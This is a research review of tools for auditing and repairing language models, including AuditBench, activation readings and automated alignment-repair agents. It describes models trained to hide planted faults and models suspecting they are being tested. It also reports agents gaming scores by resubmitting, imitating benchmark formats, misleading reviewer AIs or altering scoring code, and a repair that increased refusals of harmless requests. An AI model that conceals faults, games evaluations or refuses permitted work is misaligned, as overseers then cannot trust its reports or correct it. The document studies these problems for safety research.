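Text readings were also used to investigate a fault that nobody had planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the user mentioned vodka and the model answered in Russian. The text readings had already referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and they suggested that the model was treating the user as someone whose first language was "really" Russian. The model still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", so the word wasn't needed to cause the switch.

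The researchers found the same pattern in five conversations, in each of which the model switched to a different language. The readings mentioned the eventual language well before the model used it and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that somebody had translated foreign-language questions into English for training but left the answers in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to detect faint signs of a user's native language. They then checked the training data and found such pairs.

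The paper presents the data as support for the hypothesis, while Anthropic's announcement goes further and calls the data the cause of the switching. Neither reports that anyone removed or corrected the pairs, retrained the model and checked whether the switching stopped. Anthropic may well have done this, but the published case includes only the diagnosis.

The diagnosis may not have needed the readings either. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave two Claude models a written description of the behaviour without its cause, and asked each model ten times for five possible explanations. Claude Opus 4.1 put the mismatched training pairs first in nine of ten lists. Claude Opus 4.5 put them first in three lists and among the top three in six. Both models predate the paper, so they couldn't have learned the answer from it.

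The researchers already knew the cause when they wrote the description, which could have affected what they included. Even so, "it answers English questions in Russian" fairly directly suggests searching for English questions paired with Russian answers, which a simple language-detection program could have done. The readings may still have helped Anthropic's staff decide which explanation to check first, but nobody compared their progress with that of a team working only from the conversations.

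### How many claims are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured false claims by checking the readings against the text the model had just processed. According to figures quoted by Zhang and Turner, the Opus 4.6 tool's claims were right 64% of the time about the general theme, 28% of the time when they named a person, place or other entity, and 24% of the time about finer details. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, the tool correctly identified the subject but named a source that the text didn't mention.

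*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate test of four smaller tools that Anthropic had released. To measure how much useful information the readings contained, the researchers also gave a language model only the reading and asked it to pick the true continuation of the original text from ten options.

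| Model that the tool reads | True continuation picked | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

A reading can be mostly wrong and still identify the text it came from. One source text gave a musician's stage name and real name. The reading contained several different made-up real names, but anyone who saw it would know that the text was about someone's real name. This resembles the slices that were easy to describe but didn't reveal a true weakness, because a reader can recognise the topic and still be misled about the details.

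Lek and colleagues checked claims only against the preceding text. A claim that the text doesn't support might still reflect something the model had inferred, so the last column doesn't show that three quarters of the claims are false descriptions of the model's internal state.

More training doesn't reliably reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their rate stayed roughly flat during training of the Claude tools. When Lek and colleagues trained new tools for three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. In Zhang and Turner's ordinary version, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6%.

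In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had a language model check the readings and give extra reward for accurate claims during a short period at the end of training. This made checkable claims substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other tests. When they used the reward throughout training, the writer learned to avoid errors by being vague.

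Bazzani and Mossing also compared text readings of a model's activations with the documents that produced them. They asked the small model Qwen3-8B to identify an essay writer's first language, a blogger's age group or the period when a book was written. Qwen3-8B was usually more accurate when given readings of its own activations than when given the document. But the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the document than Qwen3-8B did from either. Whether a reading adds anything therefore depends partly on how much its reader could learn from the original text.

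### Trusting themes over details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise auditors to look for themes in the readings rather than rely on individual claims. They give more weight to claims that recur at several points in the text, and they try to confirm important findings by another method. Their data support the first two practices, since general claims were true more often than specific ones, and recurring claims more often than isolated ones.

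They applied this rule when Opus 4.6 ignored a calculator they had rigged to give 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Some readings referred to deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer, not in the words before it. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. A separate analysis of its features showed that it had worked out 491 before using the calculator and relied mainly on its own result.

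The evidence for the rule comes from claims about the text, which a reader can check, but auditors most want to know about the model's aims and suspicions, which are harder to check in that way. The same writer also produces every reading, so a theme may recur because the writer repeats a mistake.

Anthropic has used the readings to estimate how often Claude suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. The readings pointed to this in 26% of problems from a standard programming test, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the rate fell or stayed level when they made test questions more realistic. They conclude that the readings can detect unspoken suspicion.

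Šekrst and Geld object that a model might only be detecting that a prompt looks artificial or follows a familiar test format. The readings would then change in the same way, even if the model had no belief about being tested. This objection seems right, and it limits what an auditor can conclude from the word "suspects" in a reading. The absence of such a reading shouldn't reassure an auditor either, because in the blackmail test the readings showed suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it. This was partly because the researchers sampled only 50 points in each long answer.

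### Predicting the effect of a change

Karvonen and colleagues, who include three of the researchers behind the natural language autoencoder, tested whether the readings explain ordinary faults well enough to predict what would prevent them. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misread a short function for generating random numbers, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers. After the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in one of 30 answers.

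The researchers collected many such cases and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given change to the prompt would affect the behaviour. In one condition, Claude saw only the conversation. In others, it could also use text readings, a sparse autoencoder or a tool that answers questions about activations. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two models tested. The result held when other AI models made the predictions and when the researchers varied how many readings the predicting model could request.

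The readings usually mentioned both the faulty behaviour and the feature that the change would affect, but they included an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered. The audit of the test model didn't require such a statement. The model's hidden aim came from training, so a mention of reward-model bias in the middle of a recipe was a clue. When the cause is already in the prompt, a reading that mentions it may tell the auditor nothing new.

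For faults like the misread function, an auditor can edit the prompt and run the model again. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability tools matter most where an auditor can't run such an experiment, for example to find out whether unspoken suspicion changed a model's behaviour in a safety test. Their result gives some reason to doubt the readings in those cases too, though they didn't test such cases directly.

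## When accurate evidence does not help the investigator

An auditing tool that works on one planted fault may not work on others. AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues released in February 2026, lets researchers test tools on 56 models that cover 14 planted behaviours. Some models flatter every user, some subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests, and some pass the tests for impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers. The benchmark's most useful finding is that a tool can find accurate evidence of a fault without making an auditing agent more likely to identify it.

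### Planting a behaviour and hiding it

All the models in the main results started as Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. The researchers trained each behaviour into some models using conversations that showed it, and into others using 40,000 invented documents about researchers discovering it in a fictional model called PRISM-4. The audited models also call themselves PRISM-4.

The researchers then trained the models to hide what they had learned, again in two ways. In the imitation method, a model learned to imitate conversations from which software had removed any confession. In the contrast method, it was given confessions as examples to avoid and denials as examples to follow. Combining the fourteen behaviours with the two ways of planting them and the two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

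When they announced the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that, before the hiding step, models that had learned their behaviour from documents admitted it on about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for models that had learned it from conversations. Models that learn a fault from descriptions seem more able to describe it.

### Scoring an audit

The auditing agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. It is told that the audited model has a planted behaviour, but not which one. In every configuration, the agent can chat with the audited model and change that model's instructions. Twelve of the 13 configurations each add one tool. The agent keeps a log, writes a file on each behaviour it suspects and narrows these to a list of ten at the end. The audit succeeds if Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges that any of the ten entries describes the planted behaviour. The researchers ran 16 audits of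 each model in each configuration.

The scoring is generous because it doesn't penalize wrong entries. A developer who received the same ten reports might have to investigate nine false ones.

The researchers also ran two tests of each tool without the agent. In the guessing test, Haiku reads a fixed batch of the tool's output and makes ten guesses at the planted behaviour. In the evidence test, Sonnet is told the behaviour and judges whether each piece of output would lead an auditor towards it.

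The evidence test is easier because a clue is much easier to recognise when you know the answer. A forum post from May 2026, *NLA verbalizations on AuditBench Llama 70B*, applied both tests to text readings from a natural language autoencoder. One planted behaviour is leaving loopholes when writing the reward functions that score an AI in training. For this behaviour, the readings scored 0 on the guessing test and 0.34 on the evidence test, on a scale from 0 to 1.

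### Which tools helped

The table shows how often the agent succeeded, averaged over all 56 models.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What the agent receives | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Replies to its own messages | 35.5% |
| Text completion with varied prompts | Openings of documents and how the model continued them | 58.0% |
| User sampling with varied prompts | Messages the model wrote in the user's role | 53.2% |
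| Prefilling with varied prompts | Answers that somebody else began and the model finished | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the varied prompts | One output at a time, from the agent's own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | Summaries of 50 test conversations, with full transcripts on request | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | A normal reply and one from a model pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use an auxiliary model to write 20 or 100 different prompts at a time. The software runs the audited model on all of them and gives the agent every prompt with its result. Without the auxiliary model, the same techniques were no better than chat.

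User sampling, which makes a model write users' messages, worked especially well on models that give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treat everyone else normally. An agent that never mentions Anthropic will see nothing odd. With user sampling, these models invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the models treated staff of different AI companies. It succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of one such model and 14 of 16 of another, whereas none of the tools that read activations helped.

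### Easy and hard targets

Five tools used the models' activations. One was a sparse autoencoder, and another was an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions in words about another model's activations. A third, the logit lens, shows which words a model's middle layers already predict. The other two, including honesty steering, add a fixed list of numbers to the activations to change how the model answers.

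These tools helped mainly on models that had learned from documents and had learned to hide their behaviour by the imitation method, where they raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations and used the same hiding method, the rate stayed at about 34%. On models that had learned to hide by the contrast method, the agent did almost four points worse with these tools than with chat alone.

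The sparse autoencoder did help with one model that was sceptical of AI regulation. With chat alone, the agent identified this scepticism in one of 16 audits. With the autoencoder, it saw features about AI governance, asked about policy and succeeded in eight. However, it succeeded in 14 with the activation oracle and in 15 with varied text completions or varied prefills.

How well the best tool overall worked also depended on how the models had been trained. With that tool, varied text completions, the agent succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits on the two groups that had learned from documents. Since the four groups are equal in size, the overall rate of 58.0% implies a rate of about 31% on models that had learned from conversations. When those models had also been through contrast training, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

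Contrast training hurt the activation tools, which is surprising because it taught the models only what to say in conversation. Text readings may have the same weakness. In the forum post, one way of choosing which readings to show scored 0.40 on the guessing test before any hiding step, 0.31 after imitation training and 0 after contrast training. These scores come from only five runs per model.

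Commenting on the announcement by Sheshadri and colleagues, one reader took the AuditBench results as evidence against using this kind of interpretability for audits. Another replied that the results count mostly against current methods, since researchers have tried only a few of the possible approaches. The second reading seems safer, but an auditor who needs a tool now has to choose from current methods.

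### How the evidence gets lost

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest three reasons why good evidence may not lead to a successful audit. The agent may not use the tool, noise in the tool's output may distract it, or it may see the evidence but fail to form the right hypothesis. *Lightweight Tool Probing* (2026) divides failures in a similar way for agents that must learn how their tools behave. It measures how often an agent fails to investigate a tool, investigates without getting usable evidence, or has the evidence but still acts wrongly.

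A made-up example shows why the division matters. Suppose an agent uses a tool in a third of its audits, gets clear evidence in 80% of those, and draws the right conclusion from 60% of that evidence. The tool then leads to success in

1/3 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 16%

of audits. A tool that always gave clear evidence would raise this to 20%, whereas an agent that always used the existing tool would reach 48%.

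This kind of neglect was common in AuditBench. Agents that had plain text completion did not use it in two thirds of their audits. In models trained on documents, varied completions reliably exposed some behaviours, but agents with the plain version succeeded on those behaviours only about 15% of the time. They also used prefilling badly, often starting the model's answer with words it would probably have produced anyway.

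Petri is an example of a tool that can distract an agent. It uses one AI to hold test conversations with the audited model and another to summarise them, and its standard scenarios are mostly about chances to commit sabotage. Agents that read the summaries sent the model about a third as many test messages as agents with chat alone, and half of the agents with summaries used their messages to test ideas from Petri, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. The summaries helped agents notice models that defer to users who are wrong, raising the number of successful audits from 17 to 41 of 64, but made them worse at noticing models that withhold information to protect animals, lowering the number from 60 to 37.

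Honesty steering caused a more direct problem. The steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agents investigated those instead.

In other audits, the agent had the right evidence but misunderstood it. For a model that hard-codes test answers, the sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The feature was on the right subject, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for hard-coded answers. Another model becomes much more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this correctly in plain words, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

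The researchers support these explanations with counts and selected cases, but they didn't measure how much of the gap each one accounts for. The auxiliary model comes closest to an experimental test of neglect, because it does the prompting for the agent. But it also supplies more varied prompts than the agent would have written, so heavier use may not be the only reason for the improvement.

### Words and example conversations

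The three best tools in AuditBench return examples of what the model wrote. Petri's summaries, the activation oracle and the sparse autoencoder's labelled features describe the model instead, and they did worse. AuditBench can't show that examples are more useful to an auditing agent than descriptions, because it was not built to isolate that difference.

The tools differ in too many other ways. An agent can give the varied-prompt tools a hint about what to explore and call them again. The activation oracle and sparse autoencoder return results from the same 50 general prompts every time, and few of those prompts would trigger a behaviour that appears only in certain conversations. Honesty steering returns examples too, and it had the lowest success rate in the table. Every agent could also chat with the model, so none had to rely on descriptions alone.

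Text completion makes it even harder to separate examples of a model's writing from descriptions of its failures. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own fault may describe that fault when given the opening of a report to continue. The output would then be both an example and a description, which could explain why the tool did so much better on those models. A proper comparison would give some agents Petri's summaries, others the transcripts behind them, and others both.

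### Better tools and stronger agents

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to get a clearer description from the audited model itself. They used nearly 600 models with known planted behaviours to train one small add-on that makes such models describe what they have learned. AuditBench's agent succeeded 59% of the time with this add-on, 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best tool that reads activations. They ran the test before Sheshadri and colleagues corrected and retrained some of the models, so the 59% isn't comparable with the 58.0% for varied text completions.

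The add-on produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models (89%). The agent's lower success rate suggests that the gap remains even when the evidence is a plain statement of the fault. One likely reason is that many of the statements are false. The add-on tends to report the behaviours it learned to report even when a model lacks them. In one test, it reported something like deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of answers from two models that do underperform on purpose, and in 15.8% of answers from models that don't.

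Activation oracles have a similar problem. To reduce invented and vague answers, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues changed how they train an oracle (*Building Better Activation Oracles*, 2026). They describe the gains in capability as marginal, although the oracle became much more pleasant to use.

A more capable agent might use the same tools better. Haiku 4.5 was a small model even in 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better agents may need less help. None of these studies reran the AuditBench tools with a much stronger agent.

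The closest evidence, the test by Karvonen and colleagues, is discouraging. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 predicted the effects of prompt changes no better with activation tools than without them, even after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night improving each tool's instructions and settings. The tools improved some predictions, but these gains were offset by cases where the output misled Opus or lacked the relevant information. But predicting the effect of a known change differs from finding an unknown fault, so a stronger agent might still do better on AuditBench.

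### Planted faults and an accidental one

Karvonen and colleagues point out that planted behaviours may be unusually easy to detect. Such a behaviour can show up in a model's activations even when nothing in the prompt refers to it, as can the reward-model bias behind the chocolate recipes.

How researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easily tools can detect it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted three harmless habits in small models, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that the models showed each habit about equally often, but the tools still revealed the habits much more easily with some methods than with others. Mixing the habit into a stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how real faults arise, often made it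 harder to detect.

A clumsily planted fault can also make a tool look worse than it is. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 19 of these models and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general abilities. Because the bias can go in either direction, AuditBench's percentages are a poor guide to how often an audit of a real product would succeed.

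The benchmark also stops once the agent has named the behaviour. Nobody used the agents' reports to repair a model, so a report that earned full marks might still be too vague to act on.

Sheshadri and colleagues did repair one fault, which they had introduced by accident. They had an AI search 11,060 audit records for odd behaviour that nobody had planted. It found that some models, after finishing an answer, went on to write the user's next message. The researchers built a classifier for this behaviour and found it in 20.3% of the records, almost all from models with contrast training. They then looked at the training data, where an average of 11.2% of the pairs had a user's message as the reply to imitate. After they corrected the data and retrained the models, the rate in the worst-affected model fell from 66.3% to 0.6% on a targeted test.

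## Repairing alignment failures from a definition and a score

Sheshadri and colleagues could tell their accidental fault was gone because they used a classifier to count how often it occurred. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents tests for ten known alignment failures and left them to find repairs. Each agent also received a written definition of the failure. The agents made progress on all ten, but the study doesn't show whether the definitions helped, because every agent had one.

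### What the agents received

For each failure, the researchers chose a small open model that clearly showed it. Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on that model in parallel. Their briefing contained:

- a definition of the failure as a specific behaviour
- an explanation of the score
- the names of three to five benchmarks, with what each one measures, the model's current score and a one-line hint
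- a notice that a held-out test existed, without its name
- rules, including bans on using benchmark data and on copying answers from a stronger model

The hallucination briefing, for example, defined the goal as asserting only what a source document supports and sticking to a correct verdict under pressure. One of its hints was to answer using only what the passage states.

The agents therefore had a description of the failure, and the hints were close to repair instructions. They had no examples from the benchmarks, though their methods could produce failing examples by prompting the model.

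### One run on deception

The target in the deception run was Gemma-2-2B, which sometimes contradicted its own beliefs under pressure. The benchmarks compared its answers under pressure with its answers to neutral prompts.

Four other agents first surveyed the research literature, including work on why the failure arises. Each of the five main agents then read the survey and the results so far, ranked a few ideas and wrote a short paper on the best one. Other AIs checked the code against the rules and the paper. If the code passed, it trained Gemma for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the result. The agent shared the score with the others and started its next attempt with only a file of notes from earlier ones. This continued for up to 48 hours, and the team proposed about 160 methods.

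The winning paper argued that Gemma had learned the facts but that the prompt overrode them. When asked directly, Gemma named Canberra as the capital of Australia, but when a passage named Sydney, its output agreed with the passage. Training it to ignore such passages might also teach it to ignore legitimate instructions. The agent therefore used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a planted statement was true. It used Gemma's own answers to neutral questions to train it to continue from the true statement and correct the false one.

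Every paper had to explain why the failure arises, so the agents wrote many explanations of their own. The score measures only the repair, and a method may work for reasons other than the ones in its paper.

### How the score works

For each benchmark, the share of the gap closed is

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

which is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the model becomes perfect. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares. With three benchmarks, that means multiplying the three shares and taking the cube root.

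Suppose a model starts with scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 on three benchmarks. A method raises the first two to 0.9 and leaves the third alone, so it closes 0.8, 0.75 and 0 of the gaps to a perfect score of 1. The ordinary average of these shares is 0.52, but the overall score is the cube root of their product, which is 0, so an agent can't succeed by ignoring the hardest benchmark. If the method also raised the third score to 0.52, that share would be 0.2 and the overall score would be the cube root of 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.2, or about 0.49.

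The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, school maths or ability to follow instructions. This check was loose, because a drop counted only if it exceeded roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods made the model worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

### Results on ten failures

The study's first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), gives the share of the gap closed for each failure. The last column shows the highest score among human researchers' ideas, counting any idea that failed the capability check as 0%. A dash means no researcher proposed an idea for that failure.

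| Failure | Agents' best method | Best human idea |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | 0% |
| Deception | 82% | 51% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in other material) | 79% | 2% |
| Jailbreaks (giving harmful help when tricked) | 67% | 10% |
| Social bias | 60% | 0% |
| Privacy violation | 57% | – |
| Power seeking | 41% | 0% |
| Hallucination | 40% | – |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | – |
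| Sycophancy | 26% | 12% |

The top-scoring method for each failure also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. For further tests, the researchers used whichever leading method did best on that benchmark. The gains persisted in models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

The strictest test was an audit with Petri, because the researchers had not used its results to choose a method. The audit held conversations of one, three or five turns in new scenarios, and a judge scored the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The repaired models did better in almost every case, but by very different amounts. In three-turn audits, susceptibility to prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1, whereas deception fell only from 7.5 to 5.7. The deception method had closed 82% of the gap on benchmarks, but the model was still fairly deceptive in open conversation. Another deception method, from the middle of the leaderboard,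 did about as well in the audit, at 5.4.

In an early trial on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, while Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 was optimising the same audit that produced these figures, so the trial is weaker evidence of a general repair.

### The comparison with human researchers

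Twenty-eight safety researchers contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. Each researcher had worked in the field for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea for each failure.

The setup of this comparison strongly favours the agents. The human researchers never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which will have been lucky. Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the deception gap and humans 20%, but the agents' figure averages the winners of several runs, while the humans' figure averages all six proposals. Chen and colleagues don't treat the results as a direct comparison.

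The best human idea for fixing deception was also close to the agents' best one. Both trained Gemma to give the same honest answer with and without pressure, and differed mainly in their refinements. Much of the agents' advantage probably came from being able to test and adjust their ideas rather than from understanding the failure better.

Starting from a human idea did not help the agents. Thirty teams that began with one scored about the same as 30 that chose their own direction. In a separate test on jailbreaks, giving five agents five different human ideas made no difference to the final score. Their methods were more varied at first than those of teams that shared one idea, but the difference disappeared within about 20 attempts.

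Some written guidance did help in an earlier study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The agents made faster progress and reached a better final result when each got a different, loosely worded direction. In preliminary tests, a pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance made progress much worse, partly because many of the ideas sounded sensible but didn't work.

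### Whether the definition contributed

None of the experiments removed the definition or changed its wording. When agents worked on sycophancy, the best score fell from 29.4% to 20.7% without the literature survey, and from 23.3% to 17.1% without the shared results. Each condition had only one run, and repeated runs of the same condition had varied by more than these differences. In another experiment, restricting the training methods and data that agents could use changed the results a great deal, but the defined failure stayed the same.

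Removing the definition wouldn't have shown whether written descriptions helped, because the agents could also learn what to fix from the hints and benchmark descriptions. A clean test would give some agents only scores, with labels such as "test A", and give others the definition, failing examples or both. As with GEPA, a process that includes a written description worked, but nobody measured the description's effect separately. The study shows that a definition plus repeatable tests can be enough to find a repair.

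The runs with a single benchmark suggest that a definition can't make up for missing tests. One team working on prompt injection had only one benchmark to improve. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second, and the model got worse on a third. The method did generalise to the held-out test, where Chen and colleagues reported that it closed 69.4% of the gap.

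In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, three teams of agents each worked on a different benchmark. Every team improved its score on its own benchmark, but its winning method changed the average score on three other benchmarks by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers mention no change to the definition in these runs, so the agents presumably still read about the general failure but fixed only what their benchmark measured.

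### Turning a failure into tests

The failures were "well-characterized" because people had already turned them into tests. The researchers read about 25 examples and 25 model answers from each candidate benchmark to check that the labels were right and that the answers showed the failure rather than confusion about the task. They also required the benchmarks for each failure to differ from one another and ruled out models that had little room to improve.

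When auditors find a previously unknown failure, the company may have a good one-sentence description of it but no tests for it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents would then have nothing to optimise, and suggest building software that turns a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test. Wen and colleagues similarly expect designing evaluations to become the main bottleneck in alignment research.

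A one-sentence description may not be enough for an agent to build a good test. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, had an agent create benchmarks for AI research assistants and varied how much direction a person gave it. With no direction, the agent chose its own subject, and Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0 out of 100 on the resulting benchmark, leaving almost no room for improvement. With one sentence asking for a test of whether authors' replies resolve reviewers' criticisms, Opus scored 83.1. With a detailed specification and a selected set of sources, it scored 65.9. On a second subject, avoiding research ideas that had already failed, Opus scored 90.7 with one sentence and 84.4 with detailed direction. The selected sources may account for some of the difference, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the longer description.

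Without trustworthy tests, people have to judge the agents' work themselves. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could then lead people to believe that a dangerously misaligned model is safe, even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage the work.

### Higher scores without a repair

Even with tests, an agent can raise the score without fixing the failure. After the runs, an AI monitor read the records of all 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39 (2.4%). In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. If a method's true score is 80% and chance typically moves each result by about 3 points, the best of ten submissions would average nearly 85%, although the model would be no safer.

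In ten cases, agents built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight they tried to mislead the AI that reviewed their proposals. Some attempts fell into more than one category. None of the 39 attempts became a reported result, and only one, a lucky resubmission, ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted. The true rate of cheating may be higher, since the monitor relied partly on agents writing down their intentions.

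Agents in other studies took bolder shortcuts. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, agents worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score, a method none of the researchers had anticipated. *PostTrainBench* (2026), in which agents had to improve a model on a named benchmark, reports that in early versions one agent altered the scoring code and another downloaded a model that somebody had already trained.

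A score can't distinguish these shortcuts from a real repair, so Chen and colleagues used written rules to catch them. One AI monitor applied the rules to the code before training, and another applied them to the agents' records afterwards. These rules may have helped more than the written definition of the failure did, but nobody tested the monitors without them.

Agents can also follow every rule and still produce a worse model. In a week-long run on a larger model, the researchers scored ten kinds of failure at once. The best method that passed all the checks scored 21.6 out of 100. Another scored 48.0 but made the model refuse more harmless requests. The researchers rejected it only because they had decided in advance to measure refusals. Of the run's 73 rejections, 69 involved more refusals of harmless requests.

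*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a behaviour can get worse when the task leaves it out. Ten agents trained general assistants and then improved them using people's votes, and the task did not mention safety. Between the two rounds, changes in benchmark scores were unrelated to changes in people's ratings, and one model's score for giving harmful help rose from 2.6 to 24.5.

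## Whether alignment work needs explanations in words

A score can show whether a repair is working, but people have to decide what to score. The argument that they also need an explanation of the failure in words has four premises:

1. A repair has to work on cases that nobody has seen yet.
2. To find such a repair, somebody has to know what the failures have in common.
3. Somebody has to judge whether the common feature is a fault.
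4. People make that judgement through language.

The first premise is hard to dispute, because the teams of agents that each worked on one jailbreak benchmark raised their score on that benchmark and barely changed their scores on the others. The rest of the argument is less secure, because some methods repair a model through its activations or its training, and these methods use words at different stages or hardly at all.

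### From a written trait to a list of numbers

Anthropic introduced persona vectors in 2025. Each vector is a list of numbers that represents a trait, such as sycophancy, in a model's activations. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), software can derive the vector from just a written description of the trait.

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, set out the steps for a trait they call "evil". A language model answers a set of questions, first under instructions to be evil and then under instructions not to be. A second model throws out answers that don't fit. The model under repair then processes both sets, and software averages its activations over each. The vector is

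v = average activation on evil answers − average activation on the other answers

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) and (1, 2). The vector would be the difference, (4, 0). The second number, which might track the topic, would cancel out because it is the same in both sets.

Developers can use the vector to monitor a model by measuring how far a new activation h points along it, which is (h · v) / ‖v‖. An activation of (3, 7) would score 3. To screen training data, they compare the score of each training answer with that of the model's own answer to the same question, and look for answers that score much higher. They can also steer training by replacing h at one layer with

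h + εv

where ε sets the strength. They stop adding the vector once training ends. This resembles inoculation prompting, with a vector instead of a sentence supplying the trait.

Grant and colleagues tested this by training a small model on evil answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, the model scored 91.7 for evil without any defence and 33.3 with the vector. A random vector of the same size left 98% of the trait in place, and a vector for sycophancy left 95%, so the effect depended on which vector was used. Inoculation prompts worked about as well, with a score of 31.6. But when the model was already evil, the vector lowered the score by 61 points compared with further training without a defence, while the prompts lowered it by less than one point. At these strengths, each defence also blocked about half of a harmless habit, writing in capital letters, in another version of the data.

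The description served only to produce two sets of answers. A developer who already had evil answers and ordinary ones could do the subtraction without describing the difference.

### Choosing features to remove

In concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, words come in later. Software first splits the model's activations into features, using either a sparse autoencoder or principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most. A person then works out what the features mean and picks the unwanted ones. During training, software removes each chosen direction u, scaled to length 1, from every activation:

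h′ = h − (h · u)u

If h is (3, 7) and u is (1, 0), removing the component of h along u leaves (0, 7). The model has to learn its task without using that direction. After training, developers run the model without the removal step.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, tested the method mainly on emergent misalignment from training on insecure code. They report that it reduced this misalignment roughly tenfold in one model and sixfold in another.

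A person's interpretation may not have been necessary, though. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRASP, which finds the unwanted direction without labels. The table gives the paper's comparison on a 32-billion-parameter coding model. The task score is the share of completions with security flaws, and higher is better here only because the training was meant to teach the model to write them.

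| Method | How it finds the direction | Misaligned answers | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Concept ablation, principal components | Labelled features | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| Concept ablation, sparse autoencoder | Labelled features | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| Gradient method, two passes through the data | Answers labelled misaligned or aligned | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, three passes | No labels | 0.0% | 92.3% |

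The concept ablation figures apparently come from the original paper, so the training runs may have differed. The last two rows are a fairer comparison because both methods use the same kind of repair and differ mainly in how they find the direction.

### Repairs without an explanation

GRASP trains the model twice. The first run is ordinary training that adds a small set of adjustments to the model's weights. For each part of these adjustments, the software finds the single strongest pattern, which it represents by two lists of numbers, u and v. It then throws the adjustments away and trains again, removing that pattern from each proposed change g:

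g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ

where ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ measures how much of the pattern g contains.

The strongest pattern should be the fault because all the examples share it. The insecure code contains many kinds of flaw, such as passwords written into the program, but it all seems to come from someone with bad intentions. The changes that teach different flaws point in different directions, while those that teach the bad intentions add up. For a large dataset, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the overlap between the pattern and the true fault is at least about

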